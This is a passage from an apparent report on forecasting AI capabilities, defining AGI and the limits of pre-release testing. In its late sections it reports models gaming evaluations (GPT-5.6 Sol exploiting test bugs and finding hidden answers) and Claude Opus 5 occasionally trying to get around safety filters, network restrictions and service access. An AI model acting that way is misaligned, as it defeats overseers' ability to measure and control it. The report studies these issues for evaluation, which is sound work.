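The first two columns rise gradually, while the last one rises sharply. A small test makes the jump look even sharper. If testers gave the weakest model 100 such tasks, it would more likely than not fail them all, and they might conclude that it lacked the ability. With 1,000 tasks, they could expect about six successes.

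Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-3 models doing arithmetic. When they counted wrong digits instead of requiring a perfect answer, performance improved smoothly with size. When they used many more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. They found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under just two scoring rules that gave no credit for a near miss. They also created apparent jumps in the performance of image-recognition models by choosing an all-or-nothing score.

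Wei and colleagues had already noticed that such scores can hide gradual progress, but doubted that this explained everything. Later experiments support their doubt. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports results on two sets of exam questions, scored by the probability that models gave to the correct answer. This score can improve by tiny amounts, yet it began to rise only once pretraining loss had fallen below a certain point. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), researchers trained small models to add numbers, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training. The results fell into separate clusters even on a continuous score. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) describes several continuous measures shifting abruptly together during training.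 The last two results come from small models, so they show that real jumps can happen, but not how common they are in the largest systems.

Schaeffer and colleagues did not claim that real jumps were impossible, so the two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. The sceptics rightly advised forecasters to measure partial progress and to use enough test questions to detect rare successes. But an all-or-nothing score is often the right one for a release decision. An attacker who completes only nine of the ten steps needed to break into a computer network fails, so a developer that watched only the final result would still see the danger appear suddenly.

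Knowing the accuracy per step also helps less as tasks get longer. For a task with 100 steps, 99% accuracy per step gives a 37% chance of success and 99.5% gives 61%, so a forecaster would have to predict the accuracy per step to within a fraction of a percentage point. Real tasks do not follow this arithmetic exactly, because errors are not independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues admit, and because a model that detects its mistakes can correct them.

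### Forecasting from other models and from fine-tuning

Training a series of small models for every forecast is expensive. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, 2024) used about 100 public models instead. Their developers had used different data and methods, so the same compute produced more ability in some model families than in others. But a few underlying dimensions of ability accounted for most of the differences in test scores, and families differed mainly in how efficiently they turned compute into those abilities. Using these dimensions, the paper found that several abilities others had called emergent followed smooth S-shaped curves that could be predicted from small models. Simpler tests could also predict GPT-4's performance as an agent carrying out tasks in several steps. The approach relies on the next model resembling its predecessors,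 which is least certain when a developer has changed its training methods.

If all existing models fail a task, their scores show no trend to extrapolate. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) describes a partial solution. The researchers fine-tuned small models, which means training them further on examples of a particular task. The fine-tuned models began to succeed at an earlier stage of pretraining than models that had not been fine-tuned, and more examples moved that point earlier still. The researchers varied the number of examples and extrapolated back to almost none to estimate when an ordinary model would begin to succeed.

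Snell and colleagues used models with 3 billion parameters to make predictions and models with 7 and 13 billion to check them. They predicted the point of emergence to within 0.1 nats of loss on all four tests, but only for models trained with about two to four times as much compute, depending on the test. They note that OpenAI had made predictions across a 1,000-fold increase in compute for abilities that small models already show.

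A fourfold lead in compute gives little warning. Bengio and colleagues report that costs rise 3.5-fold a year, and if compute grew only that fast, the lead would be little more than a year.

Snell and colleagues also applied the method to a difficult programming test on which the largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16% of problems. They predicted that a similar model would begin to succeed at around 325 billion parameters (range 250 to 500 billion). Nobody could check this because Meta had not trained such a model. The predicted difference in loss was only about 0.15 nats, even though the larger model would have more than four times as many parameters. A small error in predicted loss can therefore lead to a large error in predicting when an ability will appear.

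A developer with a finished model may want to forecast behaviour that is too rare to show up in tests. If one request in a million produces a dangerous answer, a test with 10,000 requests has about a 1% chance of finding it, but a service that handles 10 million requests a day will produce about ten. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) sets out a method based on the probability that each request will produce the bad behaviour. Researchers measure how the highest probabilities in the sample, such as the top one in 100 and the top one in 10,000, rise as the sample grows. They then extend the trend to the number of requests expected after release. Because this method requires a model to test, it supports the case for examining models before release but cannot help with the decision to train one.

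### Models trained by reinforcement learning

Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from work done after pretraining. Much of this work uses *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts tasks and the training algorithm strengthens the behavior that led to a reward. The scaling laws for pretraining do not cover this stage. In reinforcement learning, the data come from the model's own attempts and change as it improves, whereas pretraining uses a fixed set of text.

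Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, proposed an S-shaped law for this stage:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the share of attempts that succeed, R₀ is its starting value, and A is the ceiling it approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B determines how steeply the curve rises. The researchers ran one model for 100,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single specialised chip) and used the first half of the run to predict the second half closely.

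The test conditions were favourable because the model and data stayed the same throughout, the researchers measured success on mathematics problems held back from the training set, and the forecast reached only twice as far as the data behind it. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (October 2026) reports a similar limit. Its extrapolations were highly reliable up to about twice the compute in mathematics but varied more in coding and planning, which are closer to the abilities that worry people. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) reports a successful prediction from models of up to 32 billion parameters to one with 72 billion, but again only in mathematics.

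Khatri and colleagues also found that the ceiling A depends on the training method. Doing one part of the calculation at higher numerical precision raised A from 0.52 to 0.61. Some methods that looked better in short runs did worse in long ones. To predict a model two years away, a developer would have to predict its own future training methods, including ones its staff have not yet invented.

Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind made longer forecasts in two video games. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, they predicted performance at up to 100 times the compute, but only after changing how they measured it. Average game scores did not extrapolate well, so they compared pairs of agents on the same game levels, recorded which one scored higher, and converted the results into Elo ratings like those of chess players. These ratings rose steadily with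 compute. They show how often one agent is likely to beat another, but don't show what the better agent can do. The researchers also found that the best model size did not always grow with compute in one of the games, and they argue against expecting scaling laws in every environment.

Another approach is to look for early signs of an ability in a model that has had only pretraining. *Before They Can Solve* (2026), from NVIDIA and two universities, describes using records of successful work by finished coding agents to judge which unfinished models are worth training further. Across ten pairs of public models, the resulting rankings agreed closely with how well the finished versions repaired real software. But the method needs records of success, which don't exist for a dangerous task until some model has performed it.

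### How the forecasts have done

Broad measures of AI capability have risen fairly steadily recently. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many tests into its Capabilities Index. In a September 2026 analysis, it estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The best score went from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or roughly 16 points a year. A forecast that extended the trend in 2025 would therefore have been nearly right, but one made the same way in early 2024 would have been too low, because the best score then began to rise about 90% faster, according to Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*.

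Scores on individual tests have changed much less steadily. While the index stayed close to its trend, the best score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, rose from under 1% in March 2026 to over 60% in September, according to the ARC Prize Foundation. Human forecasters have not done much better than extrapolated trends. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and forecasters with good track records, wrote in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) that recent test results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

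The most useful example for release decisions comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, tracks the length of cybersecurity tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time human experts would need. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length doubled every eight months, and by February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. Two new models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then substantially exceeded both trends.

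The two estimates lead to very different forecasts. AISI put Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, at 16 minutes. Reaching eight hours from there would take almost five doublings, or about 39 months at the November rate and 23 at the February rate. By May 2026, Mythos Preview was succeeding on every attempt at all six of AISI's tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more.

AISI says it could not tell whether the new models marked a faster trend or a single break. It also could not measure precisely how far the models had got, because it had only six long tasks and almost every attempt succeeded. Its limit on how much text a model could process lowered scores, but removing the limit made success rates too high to calculate a task length. The February estimate had looked stable because leaving out any one model kept the doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. That check showed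 that no single past model had determined the trend, but it could not show whether the next model would follow it.

A later version of Mythos Preview also did better than the version AISI first tested. It completed both of AISI's simulated attacks on small, undefended networks, including one that no model had completed before. Making only one forecast per model name would have missed this improvement.

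### Predictable averages and unpredictable dangers

This record suggests that averages are easier to predict than the particular ability a developer is worried about. If, for example, models suddenly became able to do each of 100 tasks at a random moment over 100 weeks, the average score would rise by about one point a week, which is easy to forecast. But at week 40, with about 60 tasks still unsolved, nobody could say when models would solve a particular one.

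A forecaster can use a steady average to estimate the odds that a particular ability will appear within a given period, even without being able to predict the date. In this example, each unsolved task has a one-in-six chance of being solved within the next ten weeks.

Abilities are also related to one another, which can help developers predict one from another. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI sees cyberattack ability increasingly arising as a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy. A company that plans to build a model that is much better at programming should therefore expect it to be better at hacking too, even if the company never trains it for hacking.

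Whether such a rough forecast is good enough depends on the decision. Suppose a company needs nine months to build and test its safeguards against misuse. If the next model turns out to be dangerous and the safeguards are not ready, the company must hold the model back, which costs ten times as much as starting the safeguards early. Starting early is then the better choice if the chance of danger is above 10%. A forecast of 15% to 60% is very imprecise, but it is enough to make this decision because the whole range is above 10%.

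In the earlier example of valuing a test, releasing the model made sense only if the chance of danger was below about 4.8%. If a forecast put that chance between 2% and 30%, the developer would still have to examine the model before deciding. The first condition of the argument for waiting therefore holds for the final decision to release a model, but not for much of the preparation.

Preparation includes setting up security for the weights before training starts, choosing what to leave out of the training data, and building tests hard enough for the next model. AISI was already developing harder cyber tests when it published its May results. More disruptive measures, such as delaying the training run, need stronger evidence because acting on a false alarm would do more harm. Companies have already accepted some burden without proof of danger. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies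 released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

The recent errors in AISI's trend and the Forecasting Research Institute's expert forecasts were underestimates, which is a reason to prepare for faster progress than the central forecast. Forecasts can also be too high, as when GPT-4 fell short of one of OpenAI's predictions. Developers can spot both kinds of error more easily if they record their forecasts before training begins, which OpenAI said after GPT-4 that it planned to do for later large models. If a half-trained model is far ahead of the forecast on programming or hacking, the developer has reason to stop and test it before the run finishes.

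## Why there is no agreed test for AGI

A forecast needs an outcome that people can check. AISI could see whether a model finished an eight-hour hacking task, so it could tell when progress had outpaced its trend. Nobody can check a forecast of AGI that way, because people looking at the same model disagree about whether it qualifies.

Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said twice in 2026 that AGI had arrived. In March the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him how soon an AI could start a technology company and make it worth $1 billion. Huang thought it already could, and pointed out that Fridman had not required the company to stay that valuable. Fortune (2026) reported that few AI researchers accept this definition of AGI. In September, after OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, Huang wrote that AGI had arrived, without defining it. The model had been trained on Nvidia's chips, and the AI critic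 Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to say so, according to Fortune's September report (2026).

### What each definition would have an examiner measure

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Simon Willison, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, 2026). To apply this definition, an examiner would need to list the kinds of work people do, assign a value to each, and compare the model with the people who do that work now. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that economic value depends on wages, regulation, institutions and what a society chooses to reward. The examiner's values would therefore differ between countries and decades. AI would change them too, because the price of work soon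 falls when a machine can do it cheaply.

Much of the evidence would also come too late for a decision about release. An examiner can test a model on sample tasks from an accountant's job, but the best way to learn whether it outperforms accountants is to have it do their work for real clients for a year.

Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a more graded scheme in *Levels of AGI* (2023). They rate a system on how well it performs compared with people and on its generality, the range of tasks it performs that well. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) sets out the levels. A "competent" AGI performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, an "expert" at the 90th and a "virtuoso" at the 99th, while a "superhuman" one outperforms everybody. Under this scheme, the general systems of about 2024 rated only as "emerging",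 one level below competent.

A model's rating can depend on how many tasks count as "most". Suppose a model reaches the 95th percentile on 60 of 100 tasks and the 20th on the other 40. It is an expert AGI if "most" means more than half, but it isn't even competent if "most" means at least 80. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) recounts another objection, from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, that the scheme recognises only two degrees of breadth, narrow and general. They propose five instead.

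The examiner would also need to know how skilled adults perform on all those tasks. According to Google DeepMind's later framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), existing tests do not cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with human performance. The levels are clear enough in theory, but nobody has yet had the data to place a system on them with confidence.

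The most detailed proposal is *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which defines AGI as an AI system whose mental skills are at least as broad and deep as those of a well-educated adult. Its tests draw on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists built from more than a century of test results. Each of ten broad abilities contributes up to 10 percentage points to a total score, and a system that scores 100% counts as AGI.

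| Ability (10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

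An examiner could run these tests before release, which is an advantage over the charter's definition. Many are quite simple. To test long-term memory storage, for instance, the examiner might ask the model about a film they showed it the previous weekend. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics but zero in long-term memory storage because it could not retain new experiences.

The total depends on choices that Hendrycks and colleagues call discretionary. If memory storage counted for 30% and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5's score would fall from 57% to about 44%. They also warn that a model could score 90% overall while having a form of amnesia, so they recommend reporting all ten scores. People grade many of the tasks by judgement, so two examiners could give the same model different totals.

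GPT-6 Astra meets one definition of AGI but not another. The research firm Forrester had defined AGI in August 2025 as software that pursues goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating and building tools. In *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, Forrester judged that Astra had reached the first of its four stages. It credited the model with learning new skills during a session, although that learning "dies with the run". Hendrycks and colleagues' definition requires full marks for long-term memory storage, which a model with this limitation cannot get, so Astra is not AGI by that definition, however well it does on everything else.

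Forrester complained that others keep moving the standard for AGI towards superintelligence. That may be fair, but Forrester's own first stage of AGI requires only that a system be effective within a specific domain and under close supervision. It is strange to call such a system general.

### Astra and ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its ARC-AGI-3 test uses turn-based puzzle games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan how to reach it.

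ARC Prize tested the games on about 500 members of the public and set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions among the players who completed it. The scoring compares a model's number of actions with this baseline, so a model that solves a game by long trial and error gets a low score. People can solve all the games, but OpenAI estimated from the game logs in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

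In spring 2026 the best AI systems could barely play the games in the ARC-AGI-3 test. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol later reached 7.8%.

In July OpenAI argued that the harness was causing much of Sol's low score. ARC Prize used a plain harness so that it could compare models from different companies on equal terms. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, and dropped the oldest messages once the record of the game passed 175,000 characters. Sol therefore had to work the game out afresh each turn from a list of past moves and short notes. OpenAI changed two settings so that the harness kept the reasoning between moves and summarised old material instead of deleting it (OpenAI calls this compaction). Sol's score on the public games rose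 from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much output.

When Astra launched on 3 September, ARC Prize published results from two harnesses. Its Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses the context management that OpenAI designed for its models. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at different settings for how much the model reasons before it acts:

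| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better with the adapter and no reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning. With the adapter and maximum reasoning, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, though the scores came from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed this out in correcting the site's earlier coverage. The fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement within a few months.

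OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, claimed that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). The AGI Society observed in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a definition, a test or what evidence would be enough.

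ARC Prize called Astra a step change in capability but declined to call it AGI. It believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the ARC-AGI-3 games on the Standard harness, where Astra's best score was 62.7%, so a low score can count against a claim of AGI. When it launched the test, however, ARC Prize said that even saturating it would not prove AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ordinary life often has neither.

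Marcus made a related objection on the day of the launch. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he accepted that the model looked like a genuine advance and was pleased that it built symbolic models of the games, an approach he had long recommended. But he considered the key question to be how robust the ability was, which nobody knew. He expected many failures on open-ended tasks in the real world and better results where a computer can check the answer. He had made the general argument in February in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, written with Quattrociocchi and Capraro. They wrote that "AGI" originally meant flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and that others had since redefined it as success on benchmarks.

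ARC-AGI-3 partly answers that argument because its games are designed to be unfamiliar. It doesn't address the point about robustness, which matters more for release because users will put a model into situations that testers didn't set up.

The dispute over harnesses is harder to settle. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for workarounds in which a system uses one strength to cover for a serious weakness, such as a very long working memory in place of long-term storage. On that view, the adapter hides a weakness in Astra. OpenAI could reply that its customers get the same memory features, so a test without them measures a product nobody uses. Both views are reasonable. The Standard harness is better for comparing models, but a developer that wants to know what people could do with a model after release should look at the best harness anyone might build.

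Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% on ARC-AGI-3, but Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, reported 99.95% with the same model. That is a vendor's claim about its own product, though TNW reports that Nvidia also built a harness with which Opus 5 cleared every level. If these results hold up, Opus 5 already had much of the ability and lacked only the software to use it.

OpenAI revised several of the other numbers in Astra's launch post within hours of publishing it, Emily Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*. The hallucination rate, or how often the model makes things up, went from 4.2% to 2% and then back to 4.2%, according to TNW. OpenAI said most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the version, the harness and the run.

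### A system that learns on the job

Even an agreed test might not help much with the kind of AI that Ilya Sutskever expects. In his November 2025 interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he argued that the idea of AGI had misled people. He said the term caught on as a reaction to "narrow" AI, such as chess programs that could do only one thing. People then imagined the opposite, a system that can do everything from the start. By that standard "a human being is not an AGI", he said, because people start with a foundation of skills but lack a huge amount of knowledge, and learn the rest as they go.

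Sutskever compared the superintelligence he has in mind to a very bright and eager 15-year-old who knows little but could learn to be a programmer or a doctor. The company would release it unfinished, and deployment would include a period of trial and error. Patel added that copies of the same model could learn different jobs throughout the economy and then combine what they had learned, which people cannot do. The combined system might become superintelligent without anyone improving its underlying design.

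If a system keeps learning after release, a test on release day could accurately show that it programs only moderately well and can't practice medicine, yet both results could be out of date within months. It would be better to measure how quickly the system learns, as ARC-AGI-3 does on a small scale by counting actions. But learning speed doesn't show which skills the system will acquire, because that depends on the work people give it.

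Under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI, a system needs long-term memory storage to score 100%. Any system that passes will therefore keep learning afterwards, and its test results will start to go out of date as soon as the test ends. Current models are easier to examine partly because they lack this kind of memory, which also keeps them from passing.

### The AGI clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft

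For several years, the definition of AGI had financial consequences for OpenAI and Microsoft because of a contract between them. When Microsoft invested in 2019, OpenAI planned to license it some "pre-AGI technologies". If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft's commercial rights to its technology would lapse, as Willison recounts. OpenAI's charter was too vague to settle when that had happened. In December 2024 The Information reported that, under a later agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI when it had systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit.

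A court could at least understand a test based on profit, but that test measures commercial success. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that narrow technologies such as the iPhone can also generate billions. The test would also be little use for deciding whether to release a model, since a company has to sell something before it can show a profit.

In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would now have to verify the declaration (Microsoft, 2025, *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership*). OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or through 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to OpenAI's models and products, including models built after AGI, would last through 2032 in any case.

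The announcement did not name the experts or explain what they would measure. Verification would have affected payments and access to research, but not whether OpenAI could release the model. The agreement did allow OpenAI to release open-weight models that met "requisite capability criteria", a new condition that did not refer to AGI.

In February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said that their contractual definition of AGI and the process for applying it were unchanged. But on 27 April, OpenAI announced new terms. It would pay Microsoft a share of revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and up to a fixed total, and Microsoft's licence would be non-exclusive and run through 2032. Willison and The Verge both concluded that the AGI clause no longer applied. They inferred this from the wording, but it is hard to see what else the quoted phrase could mean.

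So Brockman's claim about Astra in September apparently needed no panel's approval and did not change what OpenAI owed Microsoft. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" and said that declaring it would have no significance, according to Information Age. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales agreed with Altman's description but thought the term still mattered to OpenAI because the company needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money.

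### Whether a release decision needs the concept

A developer can decide whether to release a model without knowing whether it is AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish AGI from more specific kinds of AI that could arrive before or after it. "Pandemic AI" could engineer a new pathogen that could cause a pandemic, and "cyberwarfare AI" could carry out sophisticated attacks on power grids or financial systems. A model could do either and still retain nothing a user told it the day before, which would keep its AGI score well below 100%. A model could also match a well-educated adult in every ability that the score covers and be unable to engineer a virus, since very few well-educated adults can.

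OpenAI strengthened Astra's protections against misuse because of what the model could do in cybersecurity, and it first gave access to a limited set of organisations. Neither step required OpenAI to decide whether Astra was AGI. Most frontier safety frameworks likewise set thresholds for particular dangers.

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects many competing definitions and argues against making AGI the field's goal. The case for dropping the term is even stronger for release decisions, because a developer has to act on its answer to whether a model is AGI. But breadth still matters, because a system that is good at nearly everything could cause harm in ways nobody listed. Sutskever said the whole problem with AGI is its power, and that worry applies however AGI is defined.

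A developer can take the breadth of a model's abilities into account without calling the model AGI. For example, it could treat a large improvement across many unrelated abilities as a reason to test for more dangers and to release the model to fewer people at first. Outsiders could check whether such an improvement had occurred, but they could not check whether a developer had kept a promise to decide what to do about AGI once it exists, because the developer could deny that any particular model was AGI, or announce that one was when it needed to raise money.

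## What tests before release show and what they miss

The argument for waiting also depends on tests being informative. Testers can often show that a model has a dangerous ability, but a developer that wants to release a model without special precautions needs to know that it lacks such abilities, which is much harder to show.

### From a threat to a test result

Testers start with a threat scenario, which describes who might use the model, for what, and how much harm could result. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published with Claude Opus 5 in July, uses two scenarios for chemical and biological weapons. In the first, the model gives significant help to people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, who want to make and use a known type of weapon. In the second, a well-funded team uses the model in place of the few world-class specialists it would otherwise need to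 develop a new type.

Testers can't ask anyone to make a weapon, so they choose safer proxy tasks that need some of the same skills. Anthropic's automated tests for the second scenario had models design RNA sequences and predict how well variants of a viral shell would package genetic material. Developers also run uplift trials, which compare people who have a model's help with people who don't, and ask specialists to probe the model by hand. Anthropic may skip uplift trials for a model that does not advance the state of the art.

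The next step is elicitation, which means drawing out what the model can do. A refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task, so Anthropic also tests a "helpful-only" version without safeguards. Testers give the model instructions, tools and a limit on how long it may work. They run each task several times because the model's output varies, then score the results automatically or have experts grade them.

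Finally, somebody has to infer from the scores what a person could do with the model outside the test. This step takes the most judgement. On Anthropic's automated chemistry and biology tests, Opus 5 did about as well as the earlier Mythos 5, and slightly better on some. Anthropic still concluded from other evidence that Mythos 5 was stronger and that Opus 5 fell short of the second scenario. For the first scenario, Anthropic found it hard to be fully confident either way and applied the matching protections as a precaution.

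Ziosi and colleagues warn that developers have little guidance on how to combine capability test results with the other factors that determine risk. They also find that companies often neglect how much a model adds to people's abilities, including in cyberattacks. If the model works alone in the test, testers can miss a danger that appears only when moderately skilled attackers use it for the steps they find hardest.

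### What thirty failures can rule out

A model that breaks into a test network once in 30 attempts can break into that network, and testers only have to check that the success was genuine. They learn much less if the model fails all 30 times.

If the model had a 10% chance of succeeding at each attempt, independent of the others, the chance of 30 failures in a row would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. Thirty failures therefore rule out a success rate above roughly 10%, with 95% confidence, but they do not rule out a rate of 5%. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit after n failures and no successes is about 3/n.

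| Attempts, all failures | Highest success rate still plausible (95% bound) |
|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% |
| 300 | about 1% |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% |
| 30,000 | about 0.01% |

A 10% success rate may be enough for an attacker, since someone who can try 20 times without being caught would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. Testers can easily run a short question thousands of times, but they may manage only a few dozen runs of a task that takes the model many hours.

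Harmful behaviour can matter at far lower rates, as in the earlier example of one dangerous answer in a million requests. If a model does something harmful in one run out of 10,000, testers have about a 90% chance of never seeing it in 1,000 runs, yet it would happen about 100 times in a million uses. They would need around 30,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

While staff were using Opus 5 inside Anthropic, the company's monitoring caught the model occasionally trying to get around safety filters or network restrictions and, more rarely, trying to access a service illegitimately. These attempts made up less than 0.01% of the model's monitored outputs, and the aim was always to finish the user's task. Anthropic's automated audit of the model's behaviour consists of about 3,200 investigations. If each gave a one-in-10,000 behaviour a single chance to appear, the audit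 would miss it 73% of the time. The audit's chances of catching it are better in practice, because most investigations contain many conversations and the audit deliberately sets up difficult situations. These differences from ordinary use also mean that testers can't infer the rate in ordinary use from the rate in the audit.

These limits apply only to the tasks, prompts and tools that the testers used. Even 30,000 failures with a poor harness wouldn't show what the model could do with a good one. Suppose testers think there is a 30% chance that a model has some dangerous ability, and their test would detect that ability 60% of the time. If the test finds nothing, the chance drops only to about 15%. With a test that would detect the ability 95% of the time, it would drop to about 2%. In the earlier example of valuing a test, the developer should release the model only if the chance of danger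 was below about 4.8%, so a developer with the weaker test would have to hold this model back even if the test found nothing.

### Abilities that people add after the test

A model can become more capable after testing even if its developer does not change it, because users find better ways to use it. In 2023, Davidson and colleagues made an early estimate of this effect by reviewing published techniques for prompting, tool use and further training, and estimating how much extra compute in the original training would have produced the same improvement. Most of the techniques were equivalent to increasing that compute more than fivefold, and some to increasing it more than twentyfold. The further training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Testers now use many of these techniques, so the figures do not measure how much a current test misses.

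The ARC-AGI-3 scores of GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra show that a better harness can still bring large gains. Better prompts can help too. According to Anthropic, AISI changed the prompts in one of its tests in 2026, and all the models it compared scored higher. Some of those models were older, so their earlier scores had understated what they could already do.

Ziosi and colleagues list some ordinary reasons why tests may understate what a model can do. Testers may give the model less computing power to work through a problem, fewer attempts or weaker tools than later users will have. A developer can reduce this gap by trying harder than most users would to get good results from the model. It can also repeat the tests when better tools appear, though if the weights have already been published, a bad result would come too late to withdraw them.

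### METR's measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol

Testers can also fail to get a usable result from a model that is trying hard to score well. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that tests advanced models, reported on its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol before general release. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for the software tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

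Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. METR says a model cheats when it improves its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In some tasks, for example, Sol found information about the expected answer that METR had meant to hide. The estimate of Sol's time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts.

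| How METR treats attempts that involved cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts them as failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. When a model cheats on a task, evaluators cannot tell whether it could have done the task honestly. Counting the attempt as a failure may understate the model's ability, while counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it did not do. When METR excluded the attempts that involved cheating, it had no data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the top of the resulting range was more than five years of full-time work.

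Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, completes four without cheating, cheats on four and fails two. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 67% if the testers drop the tasks it cheated on, and 80% if cheating counts as success. The time horizon is the task length at which success falls to 50%, so counting cheating as failure puts the horizon below the length of these tasks, and the other two methods put it above. The tests may include too few longer tasks to measure how far above it is.

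Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* compares the result to a bathroom scale that reads 130 pounds when you're barefoot and over 3,000 when you wear boots, so you would stop trusting the scale.

Cheating does not always matter this much. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved some problems in BrowseComp, a test of web research, in unintended ways. Correcting for three more such cases lowered its best single-agent score from 83.97% to 83.73%. In the multi-agent version, Anthropic removed the leaked answers and reran 11 affected problems, and the model still solved eight of them. The cheating mattered less here because Anthropic could repeat the work and because only a small part of a large test was affected.

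METR had also obtained a usable result from an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, whose time horizon it estimated at 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350. METR judged the model a low-risk, incremental improvement because even the top of that range was modest and the model's design and training had not changed in ways critical to the risk.

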